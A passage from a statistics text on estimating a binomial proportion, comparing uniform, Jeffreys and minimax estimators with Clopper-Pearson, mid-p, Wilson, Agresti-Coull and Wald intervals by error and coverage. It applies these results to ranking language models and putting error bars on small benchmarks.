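For 10 trials this range is from 0.14 to 0.86. It hardly changes with the sample size, approaching 0.146 to 0.854 as n grows, but the advantage shrinks. At p = 0.5 the uniform prior reduces the mean squared error by 31% with 10 trials, 4% with 100 and 0.4% with 1,000.

In the last row of the table, the mean squared error averaged over all p is 1/(6n) for the sample proportion and 1/(6(n+2)) for the uniform-prior mean. This does not settle the matter in favor of the uniform prior, because an average that gives every p equal weight is the expected squared error under that prior, and the posterior mean minimizes it among all estimators.

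The ranking of the estimates can change if the values of p are weighted differently. If p follows a Jeffreys prior, the average squared errors for 10 trials are 0.0125 for the sample proportion x/n, 0.0122 for the uniform-prior mean and 0.0114 for the Jeffreys mean. If p follows a Beta(1, 19) distribution, whose mean is 0.05, the average is 0.0088 for the uniform-prior mean, almost twice the 0.0045 for the sample proportion. So the comparison of averages is a reason to use the uniform prior only for someone who already expects values of p to be spread fairly evenly.

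A frequentist can discard rules that another rule beats without using any weights, but many rules remain. A rule is admissible if no other has a mean squared error at least as small for every p and smaller for some. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, points out that any weighted average of x/n and a fixed guess strictly between 0 and 1 is admissible, provided both weights are positive. This includes the uniform-prior mean, but also a rule that puts 80% of the weight on a guess of 1/4, which turns 7 successes in 10 trials into an estimate of 0.34. No other rule beats this one everywhere because it is very accurate when p is near 1/4.

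The sample proportion is also admissible. As we saw in the previous section, it is the unique best estimate under a uniform prior when the loss is squared error divided by p(1−p), and dividing by p(1−p) doesn't change which of two rules has the smaller error at a given p.

The uniform prior does better under the Kullback-Leibler loss. The average loss of x/n is infinite, because a sample with no successes gives a possible event an estimated probability of zero. Hartigan sets such samples aside, since their probability vanishes quickly as n grows, and finds that maximum likelihood is still inadmissible for counts in large samples. Hartigan's formula gives the posterior mean under the uniform prior a smaller average loss than x/n at every p strictly between 0 and 1, by about 1/(2n²p(1−p)). This difference is small compared with the total loss of about 1/(2n). Hartigan warns that such large-sample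 comparisons can fail close to 0 and 1 at any given sample size.

### Minimizing the worst case

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to use the minimax rule, which has the smallest worst-case mean squared error. Hodges and Lehmann (1950) worked out such rules for several problems in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, without the usual requirement that estimates be unbiased.

For a proportion, Hoff finds the minimax rule by looking for a Beta prior whose posterior mean has the same error at every p. The mean squared error under a Beta(a, b) prior is

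[np(1−p) + (a − (a+b)p)²] / (a+b+n)²

In the numerator, the coefficient of p² is (a+b)² − n and the coefficient of p is n − 2a(a+b). Both are zero when a + b = √n and a = √n/2. The prior is therefore Beta(√n/2, √n/2), the estimate is

(x + √n/2) / (n + √n)

and its mean squared error is 1/(4(1+√n)²) whatever p is. The constant error makes it minimax, by the same argument that showed x/n to be minimax under squared error divided by p(1−p).

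Hoff compares the problem to a game in which one player picks an estimate and an opponent picks the prior. The opponent's best prior is concentrated near p = 1/2, where the sample proportion is least precise.

With 10 trials, the minimax estimator has a constant mean squared error of 0.0144, compared with a worst case of 0.0174 for the uniform-prior mean and 0.0250 for x/n. After seven successes, the minimax estimate is 0.652. The minimax estimator adds √n/2 to the counts of successes and failures, while the uniform prior adds 1 to each. These are equal when n is 4, so the uniform-prior mean is minimax for exactly four trials. The Jeffreys prior adds 1/2 to each count, so its mean is minimax for a single trial.

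Few statisticians recommend the minimax estimate for large samples, because it gives up accuracy almost everywhere for a tiny gain near one half. UW-Madison's *Lecture 3* (2019) works out where it has a smaller mean squared error than x/n. The range is

1/2 ± (1/2)√(1 − n/(1+√n)²)

which runs from 0.17 to 0.83 for 10 trials, from 0.29 to 0.71 for 100 and from 0.43 to 0.57 for 10,000. With 10,000 trials the minimax rule lowers the error at p = 0.5 by 2%, but at p = 0.01 it raises it about 25-fold. If 100 of the 10,000 trials succeed, the estimate is 0.0149 instead of 0.0100.

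In large samples, the minimax estimate is only as accurate as x/n would be with a fraction 4p(1−p) of the trials. At p = 0.1, this is equivalent to discarding 64% of the data. The prior is also hard to defend as an opinion about p, since it concentrates more tightly around one half the larger the planned sample.

Minimaxity also depends heavily on the loss function. Under squared error divided by p(1−p), the worst-case loss of this estimate is infinite.

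### Ranking several proportions

The pull toward one half does not change a ranking if every proportion comes from the same number of trials. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in a method for scoring language models. Because a model's answers vary, researchers often test it by having it answer each question several times. One common score, Pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The paper proposes replacing Pass@k with a posterior mean based on a uniform prior for each question.

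With N attempts at every question and answers marked right or wrong, a model's average posterior mean is

(N × average accuracy + 1) / (N + 2)

This score increases linearly with average accuracy, so both scores rank the models the same way for every N. With 10 attempts per question, average accuracies of 0.70 and 0.60 become 0.667 and 0.583. Any other Beta prior would also preserve the ranking, as long as it is the same for all questions and models.

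Hariri and colleagues found that their Bayesian rankings of eleven models settled faster than rankings by Pass@k. On two mathematics contests, the order stopped changing after an average of about 44 and 27 attempts per question, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of Pass@k. The prior doesn't explain this difference, because plain average accuracy gives identical rankings. They treated the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts as correct, which favours their method, although simulations with known success probabilities showed the same pattern. The Bayesian calculation adds a measure of uncertainty to average accuracy.

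The models' ranking can change if each model has its own prior. In a simulation, Hariri and colleagues used results from an older version of each model as the prior for the new version. This improved the rankings when the new versions had made only a few attempts, but giving the old results too much weight made the rankings worse after more attempts.

Unequal numbers of trials can also reverse the order, even with the same uniform prior for everyone. For example, one model might have answered 1 question out of 1 correctly and another 9 out of 10. We assume that each model has a single probability of success on every question.

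| Data | Sample proportion | Posterior mean, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.900 | 0.833 |

The sample proportion ranks the first model higher based on one answer. Under independent uniform priors, the probability that the first model has the higher success probability is only 29%, so the posterior means give the more sensible order here.

The same pull can produce misleading rankings when success is rare for all models. A model with 0 correct answers out of 1 has a posterior mean of 0.333 and ranks above a model with 2 out of 10, whose posterior mean is 0.250. On a test where most models score around 5%, a model that has not yet been tested would rank first, with an estimate of 0.5. When models have different numbers of trials, the accuracy of the ranking therefore depends on whether one half is a reasonable guess for a model with little or no data.

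## How credible intervals relate to exact confidence intervals

A 95% credible interval and a 95% confidence interval have different meanings, but for a proportion both can be calculated from Beta distributions. Each standard exact confidence limit is a quantile of a Beta distribution that differs by one pseudo-count from the posterior under a uniform prior.

### From binomial sums to Beta areas

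The two kinds of interval are linked by an identity between a sum and an area. For n trials with success probability p,

P(at least x successes in n trials) = P(a Beta(x, n−x+1) variable is at most p)

Bayes's table can be used to prove that binomial tail probabilities equal beta probabilities. If n balls are thrown at random onto a table with a line a fraction p of the way across, the number that land left of the line is binomial. At least x balls land left of the line exactly when the x-th ball from the left does. That ball is at position t when one ball lands at t, x−1 land to its left and n−x land to its right, so its position has density proportional to t^(x−1) (1−t)^(n−x), which is Beta(x, n−x+1).

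For example, the chance of at least 7 successes in 10 trials with p = 0.5 is 176/1,024 = 0.172, which is also the area under the Beta(7, 4) density to the left of 0.5.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Many confidence intervals come from inverting a test. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009) explain in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* that such an interval consists of every value of p that the test would not reject. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson applied this to counts in 1934. Their 95% interval leaves out a value p₀ if, when p = p₀, there is less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low.

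By the identity, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n−x+1) and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x+1, n−x). With no successes the lower limit is 0, and with no failures the upper limit is 1. People call the interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation, but its coverage is only guaranteed to be at least 95%.

The central credible interval under the uniform prior takes both limits from one distribution, Beta(x+1, n−x+1). This interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. Adding 1 to the first parameter of a Beta distribution multiplies its density by p, which shifts probability to the right and raises every quantile, so the uniform-prior lower limit is above the exact one. Adding 1 to the second parameter multiplies the density by 1−p and lowers every quantile, so the uniform-prior upper limit is below the exact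 one. The same argument applies to any Beta prior with both pseudo-counts between 0 and 1, so the Jeffreys interval also lies inside the exact interval.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) describes the exact interval as the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed. Its lower limit equals the uniform-prior lower limit for one fewer success, and its upper limit equals the uniform-prior upper limit for one fewer failure. For 7 successes in 10 trials, the limits are as follows.

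| Limit | Distribution | Data that give it under a uniform prior | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, lower | Beta(7, 4) | 6 successes in 9 trials | 0.348 |
| Uniform prior, lower | Beta(8, 4) | 7 successes in 10 trials | 0.390 |
| Uniform prior, upper | Beta(8, 4) | 7 successes in 10 trials | 0.891 |
| Exact, upper | Beta(8, 3) | 7 successes in 9 trials | 0.933 |

Thulin describes each limit as losing both a success and a failure, but the algebra in the same passage removes only one observation for each limit. Removing both would give Beta(7, 3), the Haldane posterior, whose interval runs from 0.400 to 0.925.

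The exact interval is not a credible interval for any single Beta prior, because its lower limit uses the pseudo-counts (0, 1) and its upper limit uses (1, 0). Among priors with pseudo-counts between 0 and 1, these give the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit.

### One-sided tests and the mid-p value

Suppose someone wants to know whether p is above some value p₀. The null hypothesis is that p is at most p₀, and the p-value is the probability of at least x successes when p equals p₀. A small p-value counts as evidence against the null hypothesis.

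With counts, this p-value tends to be too large. When p equals p₀, it averages 0.5 for a continuous measurement but 0.588 for 10 trials with p₀ = 0.5, because the calculation always includes the full probability of the observed count. Armitage and Berry, in *Mid-P Values and CI's based on them*, call this choice debatable.

One remedy is to include a random fraction of that probability, chosen anew for each data set. The p-value then behaves as it would for a continuous measurement, but two people with the same data can report different results. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls randomization generally undesirable in testing and describes the mid-p value as the most natural alternative. The mid-p value, which H. O. Lancaster proposed, always includes half the probability of the observed count. It averages 0.5 when p equals p₀, and Armitage and Berry consider it particularly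 suitable for combining results from several studies.

A uniform prior leads to a similar calculation. By the identity, the posterior probability that p is at most p₀ equals the chance of at least x+1 successes in n+1 trials with success probability p₀. The extra trial succeeds with probability p₀, in which case the first n trials need at least x successes. Otherwise they need at least x+1. Therefore

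P(p ≤ p₀, given x) = p₀ × P(at least x in n) + (1−p₀) × P(at least x+1 in n)

The first probability on the right is the ordinary p-value, and the second is the p-value that leaves out the observed count. The uniform-prior probability is a weighted average of the two, and it includes a fraction p₀ of the observed count's probability. When p₀ is 1/2, it equals the mid-p value.

For 7 successes in 10 trials and p₀ = 0.5, the p-value is 0.172 if it includes the probability of the observed count and 0.055 if it doesn't. The average of the two, 0.113, is the frequentist mid-p value. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that p is at most one half is also 0.113, but the mid-p value is not a probability for p.

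*P-value* (2018) compares the uniform-prior probability of the null hypothesis with the exact binomial p-value for a clinical trial with one treatment group, and finds that the points lie "very close" to the line of equality. According to the formula, the uniform-prior probability is always smaller than the p-value, by (1−p₀) times the probability of the observed count. For p₀ = 0.5, this difference is at most 0.123 with 10 trials, 0.040 with 100 and 0.013 with 1,000.

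The uniform-prior probability matches the mid-p value less closely when p₀ is near 0 or 1. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a complication rate exceeds 5%, and 3 of 20 patients have the complication. The ordinary p-value is 0.075, the mid-p value is 0.046, and the uniform-prior probability that the rate is at most 5% is 0.019. If sufficient evidence requires a value below 0.025, only the uniform-prior probability qualifies. The uniform prior gave a 95% probability to rates above 5% before any patient was treated.

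### Priors that reproduce ordinary p-values

A posterior probability equals the ordinary p-value exactly only if the prior is improper. The p-value for the null hypothesis that p is at most p₀ is the area under Beta(x, n−x+1) to the left of p₀. This area is also the posterior probability of that hypothesis under a Beta(0, 1) prior, whose density is proportional to 1/p. For the opposite null hypothesis, that p is at least p₀, the matching prior is Beta(1, 0), with density proportional to 1/(1−p). The first posterior is proper if there is at least one success, and the second if there is at least one failure.

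Each of these priors favours the null hypothesis. The density 1/p has infinite area near 0, where p is below p₀, and 1/(1−p) has infinite area near 1, where p is above p₀. Someone who reads an ordinary p-value as the probability of the null hypothesis therefore uses a prior that strongly favours that hypothesis.

No single prior can reproduce both one-sided p-values, because the posterior probabilities of the two hypotheses must add up to 1 and the p-values add up to more. With 7 successes in 10 trials and p₀ = 0.5, the p-values are 0.172 and 0.945, which add up to 1.117 because both include the probability of exactly seven successes. The two mid-p values each include half of that probability, so they add up to 1.

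The Haldane prior also gives an exact p-value, but for an experiment in which trials continue until a fixed number of successes or failures. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) tests whether *p* is at most one half with Beta(*a*, *a*) priors. As *a* shrinks toward zero, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis approaches the negative binomial p-value for this experiment.

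The Haldane posterior matches the one-sided p-value only if the plan was to stop at a fixed number of failures. With 7 successes and 3 failures, the posterior probability that p is at most one half is 0.090. This equals the chance of at least 7 heads in 9 tosses of a fair coin, which is also the chance that the coin needs 10 or more tosses to produce a third tail. That chance is the p-value if the plan was to stop at the third failure. If the plan was to stop at the seventh success or after 10 trials, the p-value is 0.172.

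### Why the Jeffreys interval resembles the mid-p interval

The limits of the mid-p interval are the values of p₀ at which the one-sided mid-p values equal 2.5%. For 5 successes in 20 trials, Armitage and Berry found by trial and error that this interval runs from 0.098 to 0.470, inside the exact interval of 0.087 to 0.491. The Jeffreys interval for the same data runs from 0.102 to 0.464, according to the table in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001).

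Brown and his co-authors explain why the Jeffreys interval resembles the mid-p interval. They state that the upper mid-p limit is the average of the 97.5% quantiles of Beta(x, n−x+1) and Beta(x+1, n−x). They then argue that this average is close to the 97.5% quantile of the Jeffreys posterior, Beta(x+1/2, n−x+1/2), whose parameters are halfway between those of the other two distributions. The lower limit works the same way.

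Thulin points out that the first step is wrong. The mid-p value averages two probabilities at the same p₀, and inverting an average of two functions doesn't generally give the average of their inverses. The error is visible with 7 successes in 10 trials.

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two Beta quantiles | 0.396 | 0.906 |
| Jeffreys interval | 0.394 | 0.907 |
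| Mid-p interval | 0.380 | 0.917 |

The second step therefore works well here, but the quantity it approximates isn't the mid-p limit.

Fay (2026), in *Mid-p Adjustment for exact2x2*, correctly describes the mid-p interval as the middle 95% of an equal mixture of the two Beta distributions. In the example, one could toss a fair coin many times, draw a value from Beta(7, 4) after each head and from Beta(8, 3) after each tail, and take the middle 95% of the draws. The mixture is more spread out than the Jeffreys posterior because its two parts have different means, 0.636 and 0.727, so the mid-p interval is slightly wider than the Jeffreys interval.

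The mixture also provides a sounder reason for the resemblance. Its density equals the likelihood multiplied, up to a constant, by

(x/n)/p + (1 − x/n)/(1−p)

This factor plays the role of a prior, but it can't be one because it depends on the data. Near p = x/n, however, it rises or falls at the same relative rate as the Jeffreys density. For 7 successes in 10 trials, the factor increases by 24% between p = 0.6 and p = 0.8, and the Jeffreys density by 22%. The uniform density is constant, so it generally matches less well unless about half the trials succeed.

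The resemblance is a large-sample result, and in small samples a uniform-prior limit can be closer than the Jeffreys limit to the mid-p limit. For 5 successes in 20 trials, the uniform-prior interval runs from 0.113 to 0.472. The mid-p upper limit is 0.470, and the Jeffreys upper limit is 0.464. This fits the one-sided identity, under which the uniform-prior and mid-p calculations agree at a proportion of one half and stay close near it. The Jeffreys prior is closer to mid-p at the lower limit, which is far from one half. In the hospital example, the probability that the complication rate is at most 5% is 0.036 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.019 under the uniform prior, while the mid-p value is 0.046.

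Brown and colleagues also observe that the Jeffreys lower limit exactly equals the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for x+1/2 successes, and the Jeffreys upper limit exactly equals the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for x−1/2 successes, with n unchanged. For seven successes, the Clopper-Pearson formula would use 7.5 for the lower limit and 6.5 for the upper limit. Thulin also agrees that the Jeffreys interval is a kind of correction to the exact interval for the discreteness of counts, but bases this on a comparison of the two intervals' average lengths.

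### The centres of the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals

Pseudo-counts also appear in two intervals that start from a normal approximation. Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 contains every p for which the sample proportion is within z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Wilson calculated the standard error from the p under test, whereas the simpler Wald interval uses x/n in its place. The limits therefore satisfy

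(x/n − p)² = z² p(1−p)/n

This is a quadratic equation in p, and the midpoint of its two solutions is

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

For a 95% Wilson interval, z² is 3.84, so the centre of the interval is the posterior mean under a Beta(1.92, 1.92) prior. With 7 successes in 10 trials, the centre is 0.644 and the interval runs from 0.397 to 0.892.

Alan Agresti and Brent Coull wanted an interval that was simpler to teach. Theirs keeps Wilson's centre, c, and adds and subtracts z√(c(1−c)/(n+z²)). For 95% intervals they suggested rounding z²/2 = 1.92 to 2, which gives the rule of adding two successes and two failures. With 7 successes in 10 trials, the centre is then 9/14 = 0.643, the posterior mean under a Beta(2, 2) prior.

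In a comment on Brown and his co-authors, Agresti and Coull explain why their interval is never narrower than Wilson's. Wilson's formula uses a weighted average of the variances of a single trial at p = x/n and p = 1/2. The Agresti-Coull formula uses the variance at the weighted average of x/n and 1/2. This variance is never smaller than Wilson's because p(1−p) is concave. Without the rounding, the Agresti-Coull interval in the example is 0.392 to 0.897, which extends slightly beyond Wilson's at both ends.

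The centre of both intervals equals a posterior mean, but the corresponding prior changes with the confidence level because each pseudo-count is z²/2. The pseudo-counts are 1/2 for a 68% interval, as in the Jeffreys prior, 1 for an 84% interval, as in the uniform prior, and 3.3 for a 99% interval. A Bayesian would take credible intervals at every level from the same posterior.

Wilson's 95% interval is close to the uniform-prior one, which is 0.390 to 0.891 in the example, even though Wilson's pseudo-counts are larger. The uniform-prior posterior is skewed, so the midpoint of its interval is 0.64, while its mean is 0.667. Wilson's interval is also centred at 0.64, which is why the two nearly coincide.

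Jin et al. (2017), in *Approximate Bayesianity of Frequentist Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, start from the Bayesian form of Wilson's centre and look for similar connections in other intervals, including the likelihood ratio interval. At the 95% level, this interval contains every p whose likelihood is at least about 15% of the maximum. They show that in large samples its limits approximate those from Kerman's Beta(1/3, 1/3) prior, up to terms of order 1/n. The limits are already close for 7 successes in 10 trials, where the likelihood ratio interval is 0.393 to 0.915 and Kerman's prior gives 0.396 to 0.913.

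## Coverage and length of the intervals

A useful procedure produces short intervals that still contain the true p about as often as their stated level. An interval from 0 to 1 always contains p but gives no information about it. The exact interval and the credible intervals balance coverage and length differently, and the interval in most introductory textbooks balances them poorly.

### The Wald interval

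The Wald interval is the sample proportion plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error:

x/n ± z √[(x/n)(1 − x/n)/n]

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which makes x/n approximately normal in large samples. For 7 successes in 10 trials, the Wald interval is 0.700 ± 0.284. The 95% intervals for these data are as follows.

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Length |
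|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.416 | 0.984 | 0.57 |
| Wilson | 0.397 | 0.892 | 0.50 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.348 | 0.933 | 0.59 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.394 | 0.907 | 0.51 |
| Uniform prior | 0.390 | 0.891 | 0.50 |

The Wald interval is symmetric around x/n, so it can extend past 0 or 1. In *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, Hofer and Held (2022) give the example of a COVID-19 self-test that was negative for 246 of 248 uninfected people. The Wald interval for the share of correct results runs from 98.1% to 100.3%. If all trials have the same outcome, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

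The Wald interval's coverage is also erratic. Brown and colleagues calculated that with 100 trials, the 95% interval contains the true p in 95.2% of samples if p is 0.106, but in only 91.1% if p is 0.107. Coverage drops because the interval after six successes, which occur in about 4% of samples, ends at 0.1065 and so includes 0.106 but not 0.107.

More trials don't reliably improve coverage. If p is 0.005, coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The extra trial shortens the interval for samples with exactly one success just enough to exclude 0.005, and these make up about 15% of all samples.

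Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage can be as low as 87% under this rule, however large the sample. The corresponding figure for the Wilson interval is 93.6%.

### Why credible intervals have the right coverage on average

A 95% credible interval contains the true p in exactly 95% of samples if the coverage is averaged over the interval's own prior. To prove this, let f(p) be the prior density and C(x) the interval after x successes. With the coverage at p in square brackets, its average over the prior is

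∫ f(p) × [sum of P(x, given p) over all x with p in C(x)] dp

By Bayes' theorem, f(p) × P(x, given p) equals P(x) times the posterior density of p, where P(x) is the probability of x successes before anyone knows p. Doing the integral first, separately for each count, turns the average into

sum over all x of P(x) × (posterior probability of C(x))

Each posterior probability is 0.95 by construction and the P(x) add up to 1, so the average is 0.95. The proof works for any sample size and any proper prior, and for both central and highest-density intervals.

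In the earlier coin-factory example, 95% uniform-prior intervals computed after 10 tosses of each coin will contain p for 95% of the coins. The theorem does not imply 95% coverage among coins with one particular p. The table gives the exact coverage, in percent, of 95% intervals with 10 trials. Each row for a single p also applies to 1−p.

| True p | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys | Uniform |
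|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 90.4 | 99.6 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| 0.05 | 40.0 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.4 |
| 0.10 | 65.0 | 93.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 93.0 |
| 0.30 | 84.0 | 92.4 | 98.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| 0.50 | 89.1 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Average over all p | 76.9 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 95.3 | 95.0 |

The uniform-prior interval's coverage is above 95% at some values of p and below it at others. It drops from 96.3% at p = 0.69 to 92.4% at p = 0.70 because the interval after four successes ends at 0.692. The Jeffreys interval's average coverage is 95.3% in the last row of the table because that row weights all values of p equally. The average would be exactly 95% if they were weighted by the Jeffreys prior.

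The zero in the first row is exact. After no successes in 10 trials, the posterior under the uniform prior is Beta(1, 11), and the central interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% of it. The lower limit is therefore 1 − 0.975^(1/11) = 0.0023. Every other count gives a higher lower limit, so none of the intervals contains a p below 0.0023. By symmetry, none contains a p above 0.9977.

The simplest remedy is to set the lower limit to 0 when there are no successes and the upper limit to 1 when there are no failures. Brown and colleagues define their Jeffreys interval this way. For the uniform prior with 10 trials, the change raises the average coverage to 95.5%. Highest-density intervals also solve the problem, because the posterior density after no successes is highest at 0. They keep the average coverage at exactly 95%.

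Central intervals still have a second weak spot. For p just below 0.023, the uniform-prior interval contains p only if there are no successes, which happens in 79% of samples. With more trials, this dip moves toward p = 0, to about p = 0.24/n, but coverage there is still only 78%. Brown and colleagues report a similar dip to 84% for the Wilson interval. They also suggest setting the Jeffreys interval's lower limit for one success to 0, and the same change would remove this dip from the uniform-prior interval.

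### One-sided limits and the Jeffreys prior

A central 95% interval combines two limits, each of which should fall on the wrong side of the true p in 2.5% of samples. B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed in 1963 that, for continuous data and a single unknown parameter, the Jeffreys prior is the only prior whose one-sided credible limits all have the stated coverage up to an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Statisticians call such a prior probability matching.

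In a comment on Brown and colleagues, Malay Ghosh gives an intuitive reason why limits from the Jeffreys prior should have nearly the right coverage. The prior is flat in Fisher's angle θ. Estimating θ is much like estimating a normal mean, because its standard error is nearly constant, and a flat prior gives exactly the right coverage for a normal mean. Converting the limits from θ back to p doesn't affect their coverage, because a limit on one scale is above the true value exactly when the converted limit is.

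The uniform prior fails this test by a small amount. Its posterior is closer to one half than the Jeffreys posterior by about (1−2p)/(2n), which as a multiple of the standard error is

(1−2p) / (2√(np(1−p)))

This shift shrinks only like 1/√n. With 100 trials and p = 0.1, it is 0.13 standard errors, so both uniform-prior limits are slightly too high. Leaving aside the jumps in coverage, the upper limit then falls below the true p in about 1.7% of samples, and the lower limit lies above it in about 3.3%. The departures from the nominal 2.5% nearly cancel, so a two-sided uniform-prior interval can have good coverage even though its separate limits are less accurate.

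The jumps in coverage make this comparison less clear. When p crosses one of the possible limits, the coverage changes by the probability of a single count, which also shrinks like 1/√n. The jumps are therefore of the same order as the errors that a matching prior removes, so no prior can satisfy the original definition of matching for counts. With 100 trials and p exactly 0.1, the upper limit from the uniform prior is too low in 2.4% of samples and the lower limit is too high in 4.0%. For the Jeffreys prior, the figures are 2.4% and 2.1%.

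In their reply to Ghosh, Brown and colleagues split the coverage into a smooth part and an oscillating part that averages out over nearby values of p. The Jeffreys limits satisfy the matching condition for the smooth part, but the Wald and Wilson limits don't. Brown and colleagues take no strong position on whether a two-sided interval needs this property, since the errors at its two ends cancel. The property matters to someone who uses only one limit, such as a hospital that wants to know how high a complication rate might be. Ghosh doubts that matching is essential for this problem, and suspects that any Beta(a, a) prior would do well because it pulls the centre of the interval toward one half.

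### Comparisons of coverage and length

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they find the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull intervals similar enough that they prefer Agresti-Coull for its simple formula. With 25 trials, the Wilson interval is the shortest on average when p is between 0.21 and 0.79, and the Jeffreys interval is the shortest when p is slightly outside that range. The Wald interval is the shortest when p is closest to 0 or 1, but its coverage there is very poor.

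Brown, Cai and DasGupta call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". Thulin found that its expected length exceeds that of the Jeffreys interval by about 1/n, almost regardless of p and the confidence level. This approximation is roughly right even with 10 trials, where the average lengths over all p are 0.51 for Clopper-Pearson and 0.43 for Jeffreys, a difference of 0.08. With 100 trials and p = 0.7, the extra 0.01 makes the Clopper-Pearson interval about 6% longer.

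Thulin also finds that, for an expected length of 0.05, the exact interval needs about 40 more trials than the Jeffreys interval for any p between 0.05 and 0.95. This is a 14% increase at p = 0.05, where the Jeffreys interval needs about 290 trials, but only 3% at p = 0.5, where it needs about 1,540.

Approximate intervals also have a drawback, which is that their coverage can fall below the nominal level. Thulin found that with 250 trials, the lowest coverage at any p between 0.01 and 0.99 was about 88% for the Jeffreys interval, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti-Coull. The Jeffreys minimum occurs at p just above 0.01, where the interval misses the true value if there are no successes (8% of samples) or at least six (4%). Even with 2,000 trials, the minimum between 0.01 and 0.99 was at most 94% for both the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals.

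Cameron (2010) measured the coverage of the uniform-prior interval, which neither of the studies above did. The paper, *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy*, addresses problems such as estimating the share of galaxies with a central bar. The calculations used 1 to 100 trials, values of p from 0.025 to 0.975, and a stated level of 68.3%, the astronomers' usual "one sigma". The uniform-prior interval's mean coverage was very close to 68.3% at every sample size. The Wald interval's coverage was far below this level with 20 or fewer trials, and the Clopper-Pearson interval's was above it.

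Cameron's mean coverage is weaker evidence than it looks because it averages over evenly spaced values of p that span 95% of the uniform prior, so the average-coverage theorem practically guarantees the result. Coverage at individual values of p is more informative. In small samples, it oscillated widely for p below 1/6 or above 5/6, but the oscillations were much smaller by about 40 trials and nearly gone by about 80. These results may not hold for 95% intervals, whose limits lie further out in the tails of the posterior.

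Hofer and Held combined coverage and length into one number, the interval score, where lower is better. The score is the length of the interval plus a penalty if the interval misses the true p. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from p to the nearer limit. After 7 successes in 10 trials, the uniform-prior interval scores 0.50 if p is 0.5. If p is 0.35, the interval misses it by 0.04 and scores 2.1.

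One study compared eleven intervals for samples of 10 to 100 trials. When all values of p had equal weight, the central uniform-prior interval came first, followed by Wilson and Agresti-Coull, and the Wald interval came last. When the weights instead followed the Jeffreys density, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, the central Jeffreys interval came first with 10 trials and the Wilson interval came fourth.

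Each credible interval must have the lowest average score under the weighting that matches its prior, although Hofer and Held find this remarkable. For any given data, the expected score is lowest when the limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the posterior, so no other interval can have a lower average score under that prior. The posterior mean has the lowest average squared error for the same reason. The more useful finding is that the Wilson interval was among the best four under both weightings, although it has no matching prior that would guarantee it the lowest average score.

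### Error bars for small language-model benchmarks

Researchers often score a language model by the share of benchmark questions it answers correctly, and specialised benchmarks may have only tens or hundreds of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using error bars based on the central limit theorem for such small benchmarks. For right-or-wrong answers, those error bars are Wald intervals. On a real benchmark with 20 questions, some of these intervals extended past 0 or 1 and others had zero length.

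In their main simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and generated 200 data sets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy in 92.5% of cases. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, also had coverage below the stated level. The uniform-prior and Wilson intervals had coverage close to the stated level even with few questions, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

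Perfect and zero scores account for about three quarters of the Wald interval's 2.5-percentage-point shortfall in coverage at 100 questions. When accuracies are uniformly distributed, all 101 possible scores are equally likely, so about 2% of data sets have every answer right or every answer wrong. For these data sets, the Wald interval has zero length and misses the true accuracy.

The Bayesian intervals were certain to have 95% coverage on average, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the intervals use as their prior. In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues therefore drew the accuracies from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100), whose means are 0.50, 0.83 and 0.17, and also fixed them at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The mismatch with the prior made the uniform-prior intervals too wide when there were few questions, but this problem faded fairly quickly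 as the number of questions grew. Their coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the Wald intervals.

The exact values for 10 trials show the same pattern. For a model with a true accuracy of 0.95, the uniform-prior interval has a coverage of 91.4%, compared with 40.0% for the Wald interval. At an accuracy of 0.5, the coverages are 97.9% and 89.1%. The Wald interval therefore performs worse even without the favourable prior, although the uniform-prior interval no longer has exactly the stated coverage.

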